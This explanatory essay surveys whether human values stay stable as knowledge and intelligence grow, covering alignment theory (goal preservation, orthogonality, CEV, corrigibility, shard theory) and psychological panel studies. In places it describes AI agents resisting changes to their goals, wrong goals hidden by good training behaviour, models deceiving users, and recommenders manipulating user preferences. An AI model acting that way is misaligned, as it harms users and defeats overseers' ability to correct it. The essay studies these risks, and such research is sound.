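# Do human values stay stable as knowledge and intelligence grow, and what does that imply for AI?

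## What counts as a stable value, and what reflection could do to it

Human values are the things people care about, such as family, fairness, comfort, God and the good opinion of friends. Some last a lifetime, and others shift as people learn, argue and live through cultural change. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this implies for machines that may become smarter than people. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an account of learned values called shard theory, find the human case encouraging because people grow up caring about far more than the crude rewards that shaped them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are alarmed by it because human kindness seems to them the product of a long run of accidents that an AI's development would not repeat.

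A value is something a person or system cares about and that guides its choices across many situations. A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something wanted only as a means to something else. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person who likes orange juice. That person values the juice terminally, but values opening the car door on the way to the supermarket only instrumentally. Reflection means examining one's own values and revising them in response to argument, new facts or inner conflict. Value drift is change in terminal values over time, whether or not the earlier self would have approved.

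Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) divide the problem of achieving it into a technical part, how to make a system act on the intended values, and a normative part, which values to intend. The stability of human values matters to both parts. If people's values would change under reflection, engineers have to decide whether to aim at the values people hold now or the ones they would hold after reflecting.

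### Three questions about stability

A value can be stable in three senses. It can last through an ordinary life, survive new knowledge, or survive intelligence far beyond any human's. Psychologists can study the first by surveying the same people for decades. History offers some evidence about the second, though new knowledge tends to come alongside wars, wealth and new institutions, so its effects are hard to isolate. There is no human evidence about the third, and finding that someone has the same priorities at sixty as at thirty tells us little about it.

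When people change their policy after learning something, it can also be mistaken for a change in values. American legislators once split over leaded petrol according to whether they preferred government control or technological daring. When it became clear enough that the lead was damaging children's brains, they agreed to ban it, but they had disliked brain damage in children all along. A reasonable test is to ask what the earlier legislators would have done if they had seen the same facts and believed them. If they would have voted for the ban, their beliefs changed but their values did not. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to explain how learning can produce agreement. They guess, however, that knowledge resolves only some disagreements, inside some cultures, and they do not expect human values to overlap perfectly even if everyone knew everything.

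Other facts undermine the values themselves. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still happen to be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like that pill because it shaped our values for reproductive success, regardless of moral truth, so the fact that we hold them is no evidence that they are right. Dale and Saad describe how philosophers have used such arguments against self-interest, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species, and how a few have used them against morality as a whole.

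Whether any of these arguments work is heavily disputed. That matters less for stability than it might seem, because a mind can change its values in response to a bad argument as well as a good one. Dale and Saad suggest using debunking arguments as a test case, because a system that loses its alignment when it encounters one would probably fail in other ways too.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

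The standard argument about far greater intelligence implies an unwelcome kind of stability. Goal preservation, also called goal-content integrity, is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change. An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals, and replacing those goals is itself an action. The agent can foresee that it would then work for something else. Because it can judge that outcome only by its present goals, the outcome usually looks worse, and the agent refuses.

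Decision theory makes the step exact. Let U be the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent likes it, and let V be a proposed replacement. An agent acting on U picks, by definition, the course with the highest expected U. Therefore:

E[U | the agent acts on U] ≥ E[U | the agent acts on V]

Judged by its current goal, the agent cannot gain by switching to another, provided that its abilities stay the same and nobody else cares which goal it holds. Without those conditions, there are exceptions. Another party might reward the agent for changing, or the agent might have preferences about its own preferences, which Yudkowsky and Soares call meta-utilities, that favour the change. The argument therefore supports only the claim that an agent usually cannot gain by switching goals.

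Yudkowsky and Soares argue that beliefs and goals respond differently to scrutiny, so a machine clever enough to repair its mistaken beliefs may not repair a defective goal. An AI that keeps making wrong and overconfident predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix the fault, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if an AI with the goal of baking cheesecakes 300 metres tall examines that goal, it finds that pursuing it leads to 300-metre cheesecakes, so judged by the goal itself, it has no reason to change. A human observer expects the AI to get bored, but it may lack human boredom.

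The cheesecake argument describes an agent whose goals have already settled. The same authors think that before an AI's goals settle, reflection could change them in almost any direction. For example, an AI might start with curiosity as an impulse to explore, then become able to calculate which investigations are worthwhile. Unless it had also come to value the impulse itself, it could reasonably delete it as obsolete. An AI could lose kindness the same way. So goal preservation helps people only if the right goals are in place, and valued for their own sake, before a system begins to revise itself. The argument also leaves open how often training produces strange goals, which is a question for experiments.

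Humans fit this simple model badly, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. In the model, learning that the shop is out of juice lowers the expected value of going there but doesn't change how much someone likes juice. But a person who drives the same route to the supermarket a hundred times may become attached to the drive and miss it after moving away, so a means has become something like an end. Arguments and stories also change people's final goals. Some people who had seen no reason to care about the enslaved came to think, within their own lifetimes, that slavery mattered, which looks like a change in whom they cared about.

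A person can be uncertain about their own utility function, so an argument that seems to alter a value may only have revealed it. Decision theory can represent either description, and an outside observer often cannot tell which is correct. This ambiguity affects nearly all the evidence on human values. People who see discovery in the human record tend to expect more intelligence to bring more of it, while those who see contingent drift expect a smarter mind to drift somewhere else.

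### Whether better reasoning leads to better values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis underlies much of the fear about AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarize the worry in *AI Safety*: a system with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity.

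Others have long hoped that better reasoning leads to moral truth. In an optimistic chapter of *Beyond AI*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall argued that humans have become better because they have become smarter, and that machines free of our animal heritage would go further. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and directed a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research agency, holds a more careful version of this view. He discussed its history in a January 2026 dialogue with tutor vals. Around 2012, davidad dismissed AI risk because he believed in a "natural attractor in mind-space", a set of values that sophisticated minds would tend towards. Then the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had great strategic skill but no wisdom, and the idea of a brilliant machine with a pointless goal began to seem coherent to him. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts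 of human writing before anyone trains them towards goals, have since restored much of his confidence. He still put the risk at 5 to 8 percent and called that unacceptable.

The hope depends on two premises. The first is that there is something for good reasoners to find, whether moral facts or a way of living on which independent minds would agree. The second is that finding it changes what the finder wants. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second. They expect a capable AI to understand what its makers intended and to be as unmoved by it as humans are by the fact that evolution "intended" them to spread their genes. Gabriel Alfour denied that anyone has established the first. Debating davidad the same month in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he argued that neither humans nor language models have discovered what goodness is, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar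 experience. Believers in convergence reject the assumption behind orthogonality that reasoning can only serve final goals and never correct them.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. In the exchange with Alfour, davidad granted that strategic and moral ability need not go together. He claimed that, in practice, the most efficient way to develop general ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. This claim and the orthogonality thesis could both be true, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given kind of training tends to produce.

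But the evidence for davidad's claim is weak. He said that talking to language models about goodness had restored his confidence. Alfour replied that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that they amplify the parts of a user's personality that are least grounded in reality. A system trained on human writing could also describe goodness very well without having it as a goal, and davidad agreed that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. Such conversations can help show whether a machine understands a moral concept, but they are poor evidence of whether that concept governs its behavior.

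One can also believe in moral truth but doubt that machines will follow it. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein said on Forethought's podcast that he expected "what's objectively good" and what humans would want on reflection to converge eventually, but he also discussed why smart AIs will not necessarily arrive at good values.

### What idealized people would want

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed building reflection into an AI's goal, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and thought better, do this for humanity as a whole, and adopt the wishes that converge as its goal. The proposal is appealing because nobody has to write down the right values in advance, and today's prejudices need not become permanent.

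CEV depends on human values converging as they are extrapolated. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a critique that proposes an alternative, points out that without superhuman intelligence it is very hard to know whether this process has an end point, whether it has only one, or what that end point would be. There is also reason to doubt convergence because human moral intuitions rank some outcomes clearly (an AI should not kill everyone) but give little guidance on many others. A great many complete systems of goals fit all the clear rankings, so an AI following CEV would need some further basis for choosing among them.

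The order in which people meet ideas may matter too. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one day at about the age of six, and who doubt that it would have come, or had the same effect, on another day. If real lives can diverge this way, simulated ones might too. In the dialogue with tutor vals, davidad accepted that human values depend on the path taken but predicted that the paths would converge under extrapolation. He added that a truly convergent CEV would no longer be recognizably human, and that by its standards, keeping most of the reachable universe under human control would be a mistake. Many people alive today would regard that as a disaster, so convergence would not settle whether present people should welcome the result.

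Much weaker agreement may be enough for some purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large majority of humans would press a button marked "not everyone dies", and by "alignment is hard" they mean first of all that it is hard to build a superintelligence that does not kill everyone. That goal does not require CEV to converge, although handing the whole future to an extrapolation of human wishes does.

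### How reflection could corrupt values

Even if an ideal process of reflection would end well, people using real AI systems might follow a bad one. The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised this concern for years, and the clearest statement of it starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its preferences, so an AI with a slightly wrong copy of human values might pass the error on forever. Christiano proposed instead building a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and wants to improve its understanding of its overseer's preferences. Such a system should move closer to the target if it starts anywhere near it.

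Dai (2022) replied in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseer may be wrong as well. People can give too much weight to the religion or ideology of their time. They can have bad preferences about how to form preferences, such as when they ignore arguments against their moral beliefs, admire moral certainty or, if they are powerful, prefer advisers who agree with them. They can also make innocent mistakes about situations nobody has faced before, such as which changes to make to their own minds and how to treat messages that an AI has optimized to persuade. A perfectly corrigible AI would help people pursue these distorted values. Calling this arrangement safe assumes that distorted human values correct themselves. If they do, Christiano's approach loses part of its advantage over its rivals.

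One reader answered that the basin is probably broad if people are careful, though wider in some directions than others, because errors in general principles of reasoning tend to show up when people use them. Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful, and gave a generous estimate that three people worldwide were working full-time on how to reason about values and philosophy in relation to AI risk.

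*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of unsolved problems that Dai published in November 2025, adds two ways in which new circumstances could spoil human values. AI might give people new powers, such as control over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, which could corrupt them or reveal that they were never as decent as they seemed. AI systems might also manipulate people, on purpose or by accident. Dai thinks human morality may fail in unfamiliar circumstances, just as machine-learning systems can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Dai also suspects that much of morality comes from competition for status, which can inflate some arbitrary part of human values to a frightening degree. If so, more intelligence could simply make people better at competing for status.

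No one has measured how strong these effects would be. Flattering advisers and addictive entertainment are familiar, but we can only guess how much AI would magnify them. Defences may take a long time to develop, because a filter against manipulation has to tell manipulative arguments from good ones. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai judged that this may require a theory of how philosophical reasoning works, which could take several decades to develop.

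Some human values would resist even careful reflection, which is another case of goal preservation. A fanatical creed often forbids questioning and treats doubters as evil, so a believer offered ideal conditions for reconsidering may refuse on principle, or go through the exercise already certain of the answer. A person who enjoys cruelty and approves of that enjoyment has no inner conflict for reflection to resolve. CEV could dilute such wishes by keeping only what humanity shares, but that protection disappears if one faction controls the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has noticed that this line of thought leads to counting more and more agents, including people, as "misaligned", in the sense that nobody should trust them to remake the universe according to their own values on reflection.

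### Enhanced humans as the hard case

If people cannot align a superintelligence, and would be unwise to trust an AI to do it for them, one remaining option is to make people smarter, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they describe humans as "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and an enhanced person would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. Humans also have some chance of telling who among them is actually kind. Researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might catch their own rationalizations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

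Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to the proposal: visibly altruistic candidates, slow enhancement, and a well-designed institution around them. They accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. They also don't expect enhanced people to keep up with AI; in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare the idea to racing cyborg horses built with 1908 technology against the Model T. The plan therefore assumes that governments first halt the race to superintelligence. According to a reply to *New cause area*, a post in favour of work on enhancement, a child born today with enhanced intelligence would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

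The case that such people would keep their values rests on the brilliant people we already know, and it is weaker for people far more intelligent than them. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a goal of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean. Only about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, so we would not expect to find even one among all the humans who have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen advises against going further because altering the process that creates humans carries many risks.

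Critics can also apply the book's reasoning to its own proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust AI partly because engineers grow it without understanding what is inside, and nobody can read the values off an enhanced brain either. Their colleague Max Harms, in an interview introduced by Robert Wiblin, argues that even good values in an AI would become distorted as it repeatedly improved itself. The same might happen to a person who kept rewriting their own brain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that enhanced researchers would only need to become capable enough to design an aligned AI, not stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. This is a fair reply for small improvements, because the researchers would still share our brain architecture, which gives us grounds for confidence that we lack with an AI. But in making it, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that human values might not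 survive much larger improvements.

Dai leans the same way, despite worrying about human values. In the discussion under the November 2025 list, Dai's first choice was to pause AI development. Dai preferred not to try to make AI good at philosophy until humans are "much smarter on average" and understand philosophical reasoning better.

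## What surveys and history show about changing human values

Psychologists can measure how much values change in adulthood by asking the same people the same questions over a decade or more. Most use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten types of values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Concern for other people and for nature (self-transcendence) lies opposite achievement and power (self-enhancement). Independence and novelty (openness to change) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation).

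*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two questionnaires. In one, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (against their values) to 7 (most important to them). In the other, they read short portraits of imaginary people and say how similar each one is to them. Because most people rate nearly everything as important, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores, which leaves only relative priorities. The scores cannot separate terminal values from instrumental ones. For example, new parents who start to rate security highly may want it only for their child's sake.

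Stability can mean two things. Rank-order stability is high when people keep their position relative to others on a value, and mean-level change is small when the average importance of that value barely moves. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 at age twenty, and at 6, 7 and 8 at age fifty. Their order is unchanged, so rank-order stability is perfect, but the average has risen by four points. If their ratings at fifty were 4, 3 and 2 instead, the average would be unchanged but the order would be reversed.

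### How much values move in adulthood

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times from 2008 to 2020. The participants were between 16 and 84 at the start. Over the 12 years, the average rank-order correlation was 0.44, where 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to others and 0 means that people's earlier places don't predict their later ones. It was lowest among Millennials (0.34) and highest among Baby Boomers (0.47). Each person's own ranking of the nine values in the survey was more stable, with a median correlation of 0.70.

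The 12-year correlation of 0.44 probably understates how stable values are. Between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, the correlation was only 0.53. Most of the drop therefore appeared by the next survey, with little more over the following decade, which is what we would expect if people's answers fluctuate around a fairly steady position. If these fluctuations are the same size in every survey, the underlying correlation over 12 years could be as high as 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83.

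Average values changed slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel over 11 years, including those who had missed some surveys. Universalism, which covers values such as equality and a world at peace, rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015 a year. About half of all the variation in answers was within persons rather than between them, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu interpret as value change. But steady individual trends accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation, so most of the change within persons was not lasting drift in one direction.

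The German evidence shows somewhat larger shifts. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used one panel of 242 peace activists followed for 18 years and another of 7,833 people from the general population surveyed between 1990 and 2016. Only 22 percent of the second group gave answers spanning the whole period. Members of that group were about 21 on average at the start and changed most between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Self-enhancement and openness to change became less important to them, while conservation became more important, rising from 3.11 to 3.47 on a four-point scale among those without a degree.

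However, that survey measured conservation with questions about having a happy partnership and children. People can want a family more at thirty-five than at twenty-one without becoming attached to tradition. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and they too moved towards conservation, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. So the shift is probably not just due to the wording.

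It is hard to say how much of the difference in values between old and young comes from ageing. A person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth, so no statistical method can separate the effects of age, generation and period without further assumptions. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to generation. Their strongest evidence is hedonism, the value of pleasure and comfort, which Millennials ranked far higher than the oldest generation did, while no generation's ranking of it changed over 12 years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, working with the same panel, agree about hedonism but attribute most of the other differences to age. If Leijen and colleagues are right, a society's values can change a lot while hardly anyone's own values change, because people with different values replace those who die.

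Age is a poor guide to a person's values. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, analysed answers from 80,814 people who took an online Star Wars quiz run by *Time* magazine. Schwartz's four broad groups of values accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in age, and twenty individual questions for about 12 percent. Older people cared more about showing respect and less about behaving properly, differences that cancel out when the usual scoring combines both into conformity. A flat average can therefore hide real change. But the study compared different people at one time, and their average age was only 27.5.

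Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered most important tended to be the most stable. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of 7,126 children and adolescents, found that values later changed most in those whose priorities least fitted the usual pattern of compatible and conflicting values. This is consistent with theories of reflection, in which people revise their values to resolve inner conflicts. But careless answering would produce the same result, because random answers look incoherent and change from one survey to the next.

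All these panels lose people, and the losses aren't random. The Australians who stayed to the end were older than those who left, and cared more about benevolence and less about power and excitement. Only 24 percent of the Dutch people who answered the values questions in 2008 were still in Leijen and colleagues' data in 2020. If the people whose lives and values changed most were also the most likely to drop out, the panels overstate stability.

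### What moves them

In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, or simply at two points in time. War and terrorist attacks had the largest effect, shifting conservation values by 0.94 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and regional economic events shifted them by 0.79. But the first figure comes from only three samples and the second from two. Deliberate attempts to change people's values shifted self-transcendence and self-enhancement by about 0.5.

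Education changed the four groups of values by 0.23 to 0.32. The passage of time alone changed them by 0.28 to 0.46, so these studies give no sign that education changes values more than time does. Pop and David looked for change in either direction and report positive numbers even for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so the figures are safer to read as amounts of change than as increases. Results also varied so much between studies that no single average is very reliable.

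### Whether knowledge and intelligence change values

War and recession change what people have to fear, so their effects on values are weak evidence of how greater understanding would change them. Most of the available evidence on that question is about schooling. In the Dutch panel, people with higher education gave more weight to achievement, self-direction and universalism, and less to security and conformity. But people who go to university already differ from those who don't before they start, so their education may not explain the whole difference in values.

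In the German general panel, researchers classed people by whether they obtained a tertiary qualification at any time during the study. In 1990, when most were too young to have finished a degree, the future graduates already rated openness to change 0.16 points higher than the others on the four-point scale. The estimated gap was still 0.16 in 2016. For self-transcendence, it was 0.15 in both years. Most of the difference had therefore formed by the age of 21, and the cause could have been family, earlier schooling or ability. Contrary to expectation, the graduates rated conservation slightly higher than the others by 2016.

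Changes in school-leaving laws are better evidence of cause, because they keep some pupils in school longer whatever their background. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall (2019) studied such reforms in five Western European countries and found that an extra year of secondary school made people less likely to oppose immigration. Schooling seems to have caused this change, but terminal values may not have changed, because better-educated workers have less reason to fear that immigrants will compete for their jobs.

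*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale, 2008) examined 7,070 Britons born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten tended to hold more liberal and less traditional attitudes at thirty, on subjects such as race and working women. Educational qualifications explained part of the link. The attitudes at thirty cannot have caused the scores at ten, but a child's home could have influenced both. Clever children may also be quicker to absorb the opinions of the educated people around them, in which case they might have absorbed harsher views in a society whose elite held them.

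Professional ethicists are a useful test because they examine values for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared 198 of them with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records of behavior. The ethicists held stricter views on some points, such as meat and charity, but they did not clearly behave better on any of the eight. Values guide choices, so a stricter opinion that doesn't change behavior is at most a small change in values. However, the comparison groups were also highly educated, so the study doesn't show what reflection does for people who have done very little of it.

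### Moral progress and the expanding circle

Over centuries, moral attitudes have changed far more than any panel survey could record. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives a well-known philosophical explanation. Natural selection favoured concern for relatives and for partners who return favours. But people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other with reasons that others could accept, rather than "it benefits me". Once they reason that way, they struggle to explain why the interests of another tribe, nation or species should count for less. Knowledge helps by removing excuses for discounting those interests, such as false beliefs about what other peoples or animals can feel. If this is right, better reasoners should keep widening the circle of those whose interests they take into account.

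Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the same history to luck. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that slavery mostly ended with the help of the belief that the Christian God made all human beings and gave them equal standing. That belief may have spread for reasons unrelated to its merits, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers sent missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have turned against slavery some other way, but they don't see evidence for that in the historical record. They add that hardly any society has tested whether concern for everyone can survive for a century or two without a universalist religion.

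This history does not settle the matter, because abolition as a mass movement seems to have happened only once. Christian belief was not enough by itself, since slaveholders quoted scripture too. It was also not the only source of the idea of impartial concern for all, which the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught in the fifth century BC. Singer's account explains why anyone who looked for the argument against slavery could find it, but Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right that millions of people acted on it because of something more specific.

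If knowledge pushed everyone towards the same values, societies should have grown more alike as schooling and communications spread. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values, and that a society changes as new generations replace old ones. On this view, as poorer countries grow wealthier, their values might change in the same way that richer countries' values did.

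In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used surveys from 76 countries to show that values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. The divergence was sharpest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest, though neighbouring countries became more alike. This is evidence against the simple view that information alone produces agreement. It is weaker evidence against long-run convergence, because countries moving in the same direction at different speeds also move apart for a time.

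### When an AI can change what people want

An AI that learns its goals from people could manage slow drift in their values by continuing to update, but it is harder to deal with the fact that its own actions can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model, an AI picks actions to maximize a fixed reward function. They replace this fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, so a person may rate an action highly now but poorly once their state of mind has changed.

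Their example is a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob starts out disliking them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, then over H rounds a system that always shows him conspiracies collects

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

which is more than zero whenever H is greater than 2. Over five rounds it earns 300 by Bob's preferences at each moment, and −500 by the preferences he began with. The system does not need to intend any manipulation. It has only to maximize the total of what Bob reports at the time, which is roughly what a recommender does when its makers train it to maximize long-run clicks.

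The earlier paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this effect. Its long-horizon recommender drove users towards the same narrow tastes. A short-sighted recommender, which aimed only at the next choice, also shifted tastes, but less. Penalizing departures from how tastes would have developed with randomly chosen content reduced the problem. On the paper's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-horizon system did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 percent worse than the penalized one. Because the users were simulated and followed an assumed model of preference change, the results show that the incentive can arise, but not how strongly it affects real recommenders.

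Judging everything by the preferences people start with would protect Bob, but only because he began with views we approve of. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the AI feed him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a patient who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question them.

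*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each one either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI may often do nothing. Part of the reason is that the mathematics leaves out what matters most to us. The same numbers could fit a different story in which the influence on Bob looks like education.

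### Locking values in or letting them drift

The same choice arises for a whole civilization. The case for locking in today's values is that drift does not inherently lead to improvement. If a powerful AI both serves and shapes people's wishes, each generation could approve of the next small change, yet the changes could add up to a world that everyone alive today would find worthless. Even with terminal values locked in, people could keep learning and correcting their beliefs about how to achieve those values.

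The argument against locking in values is that earlier generations would have locked in slavery. People often cannot tell which of their convictions are terminal values and which rest on mistakes, so trying to lock in only terminal values would also lock in many mistakes. Lock-in is also designed to be hard to undo, whereas a society whose values are drifting can sometimes reverse the change. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) tries to avoid the choice between lock-in and drift by aiming at what people would want on reflection, but nobody knows how to compute that.

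Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how values change instead of what they become. They would have AI systems influence people's values only in ways that keep those values coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. This seems better than either extreme, but whoever decides what counts as manipulation gains a good deal of power over everyone else's values. It may be wiser to set only a few permanent rules, such as bans on killing everyone and on making later correction impossible, and leave the rest open.

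How much protection people would need against drift also depends on how far their values would move. The surveys provide little evidence about this, because nobody surveyed became far more intelligent than people are now.

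## Human learning and human evolution as evidence about AI

AI developers may learn more from how human values formed than from how much those values shift in adulthood, because developers choose how their systems learn. Natural selection shaped human genes over millions of years, and each brain then learned from experience over a lifetime. Shard theorists think AI training resembles learning within a lifetime, while Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning about AI on natural selection.

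### How crude rewards could grow into values

Genes give people innate drives, built-in reward signals such as pain or the pleasure of sweetness. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue in the essay series *Shard Theory* that human values grow out of these crude signals through learning. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. Eventually the person has a friendship shard, an influence on decisions that is learned from past reward and active in certain contexts.

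The person ends up caring about the friend, not the reward signal. Similarly, someone can know that cocaine would trigger a lot of reward and still not want to take it.

Pope and Turner also argue that genes could not have installed most values directly. For example, each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in a location that cannot be predicted from the genes, so genes cannot attach fear to it. If that is right, a simple reward system and a lot of learning were enough to produce love, loyalty and a dread of dying. AI developers have both, which is why shard theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime (AXRP podcast, 2023, introduction to Pope).

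Turner's main evidence is how people cope with an ontological shift, a change in an agent's basic picture of what the world is made of. Turner imagines a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, whose goal is to maximize the amount of diamond in the world. It measures its success by searching its 50 most probable theories of the world for atoms arranged as diamond. When it discovers a better physics in which atoms are not basic, the search finds nothing and every plan scores zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer one plan to another, even though its goal has not changed. By contrast, physicists who learn quantum mechanics still love their friends, and children who learn that animals consist of cells still care about animals.

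The comparison shows that a mind can keep its values when its picture of the world changes, and that one obvious way of specifying a goal doesn't survive such a change. It doesn't show that a trained AI would keep its values. The human cases are also fairly easy, because people who learn quantum mechanics still believe their friends exist. Losing belief in God is harder, because something the person cared about is no longer part of their picture of the world, and people who go through this end up caring about many different things.

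Turner proposes finding out what in human learning makes people good at keeping their values, and applying that principle to AI. Turner does not claim that superintelligent AI will keep its values because humans keep theirs.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, doubted that people preserve their values as well as they seem to. Before reliable contraception, Armstrong suggested, people valued having children and enjoying sex more or less together. Contraception separated the two, and many people chose sex without children. They now say this was what they truly valued, but a survey taken beforehand would have produced mixed answers, and some people disagree even today. On this view, people seem to preserve their true values because they call whichever values survived their true ones.

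Turner replied that the desires for sex and for children had probably come from different past rewards, so contraception had not corrupted what was once a single value. Turner also asked whether someone who could take a pill to install any values, and who understood what each pill would do, would choose one that erased nearly everything they now cared about. Armstrong agreed that the problem had been posed wrongly and granted that humans adjust their values with some skill, but remained sceptical that the human method would extend to superintelligence.

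The pills are a weak answer to the contraception example. They show that people would refuse a wholesale change to their values if they could see it coming, but contraception changed what people pursued without anyone having to choose new values. Armstrong's survey never took place, though, so we can't tell how much people's values changed and how much contraception revealed values they already had.

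Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputes that genes supply only a few crude rewards. Studies of twins and adopted children suggest that genetic differences account for about 40 percent of the variation in political values (their heritability) within the populations studied. Growing up in the same household usually explains much less. Miller thinks shard theory implies that genetic influence should fade as people learn, yet the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

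High heritability does not refute shard theory by itself. If genes make company more rewarding for one child than for another, the two will learn to value different things, and the gap may widen as they grow old enough to choose their own surroundings. Miller describes extraversion in much the same way and thinks a revised shard theory could survive. But high heritability should worry anyone who hopes to copy this learning process in AI. If small inherited differences can affect adult values this much, an AI's reward system, which differs from ours far more, could produce values unlike any human's.

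*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) argues that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences in the brain. People may therefore acquire values in a less piecemeal way than the theory implies.

### Soares's argument from evolution

Soares made the opposing case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It starts from a prediction about generalization, which is how far a skill or motive learned in training carries over to new situations. Soares expects that some AI's skills will eventually generalize well enough for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. Similarly, humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

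The next premise is that general ability acts as an attractor, meaning that training moves many different systems towards it, while no comparable force moves their goals towards the ones their developers intended. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But a system with the wrong goal can behave perfectly well in training, in which case nothing corrects the goal.

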